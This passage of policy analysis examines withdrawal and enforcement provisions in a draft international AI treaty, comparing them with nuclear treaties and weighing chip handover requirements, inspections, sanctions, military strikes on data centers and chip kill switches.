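Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, withdrawal takes 12 months, and a member that is party to an armed conflict when that period ends remains bound until the conflict is over, as Finke explains. This would prevent an attacked state from citing the war to leave while it continues. But no member has tried to withdraw and no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the clause is untested. A state that thinks its survival is at stake may ignore it, or remain a member and shut out inspectors anyway.

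### Duties and penalties after leaving

A state that leaves the NPT keeps its reactors, centrifuges and uranium, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement ends. The MIRI draft tries to avoid this by requiring a departing state, during its 12 months' notice, to hand over or permanently disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

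If a departing state gave up its chips as required, its departure would be much less dangerous. But a state that wanted to leave in order to build more powerful AI would need those chips, so it would do better to keep them and leave without notice, or to hide some while still a member. The requirement would work best on a government that wanted to leave for some other reason and could manage without advanced AI.

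The draft also allows other countries to act against a state that breaks its rules, whether or not that state is still a member. They should normally try measures such as sanctions first. As a last resort, they may sabotage the state's AI development, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. They must publicly state their purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and the governing council must review what they did. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified attack or treat it as aggression.

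Under one provision, an attack must end once the coalition of member states certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, which could encourage the attacked state to readmit inspectors. Iran had no such assurance in June 2025, and has none now. The attacked state could use an inspection to protect itself if it had abandoned its project, but would have strong reason to keep inspectors out if it still had chips and meant to use them.

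Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran and Operation Desert Fox in Iraq as precedents for enforcement, but both countries also curtailed inspections in response. For an attack under the AI treaty to turn out differently, the attacked state would have to believe that the attacker would stop when the treaty required it to.

The promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. They would be the governing council's first members, and the draft requires the council's consensus for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. Either could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own territory, leaving the other to choose between doing nothing and attacking a nuclear power.

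Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to discourage withdrawal. One is to install switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Another is to put the most important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left the treaty. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf show that a host country may be unable to protect such data centers. Either arrangement would also require a great power to let foreigners control equipment it considered vital to its security, and a power that feared an attack would be the least willing to agree.
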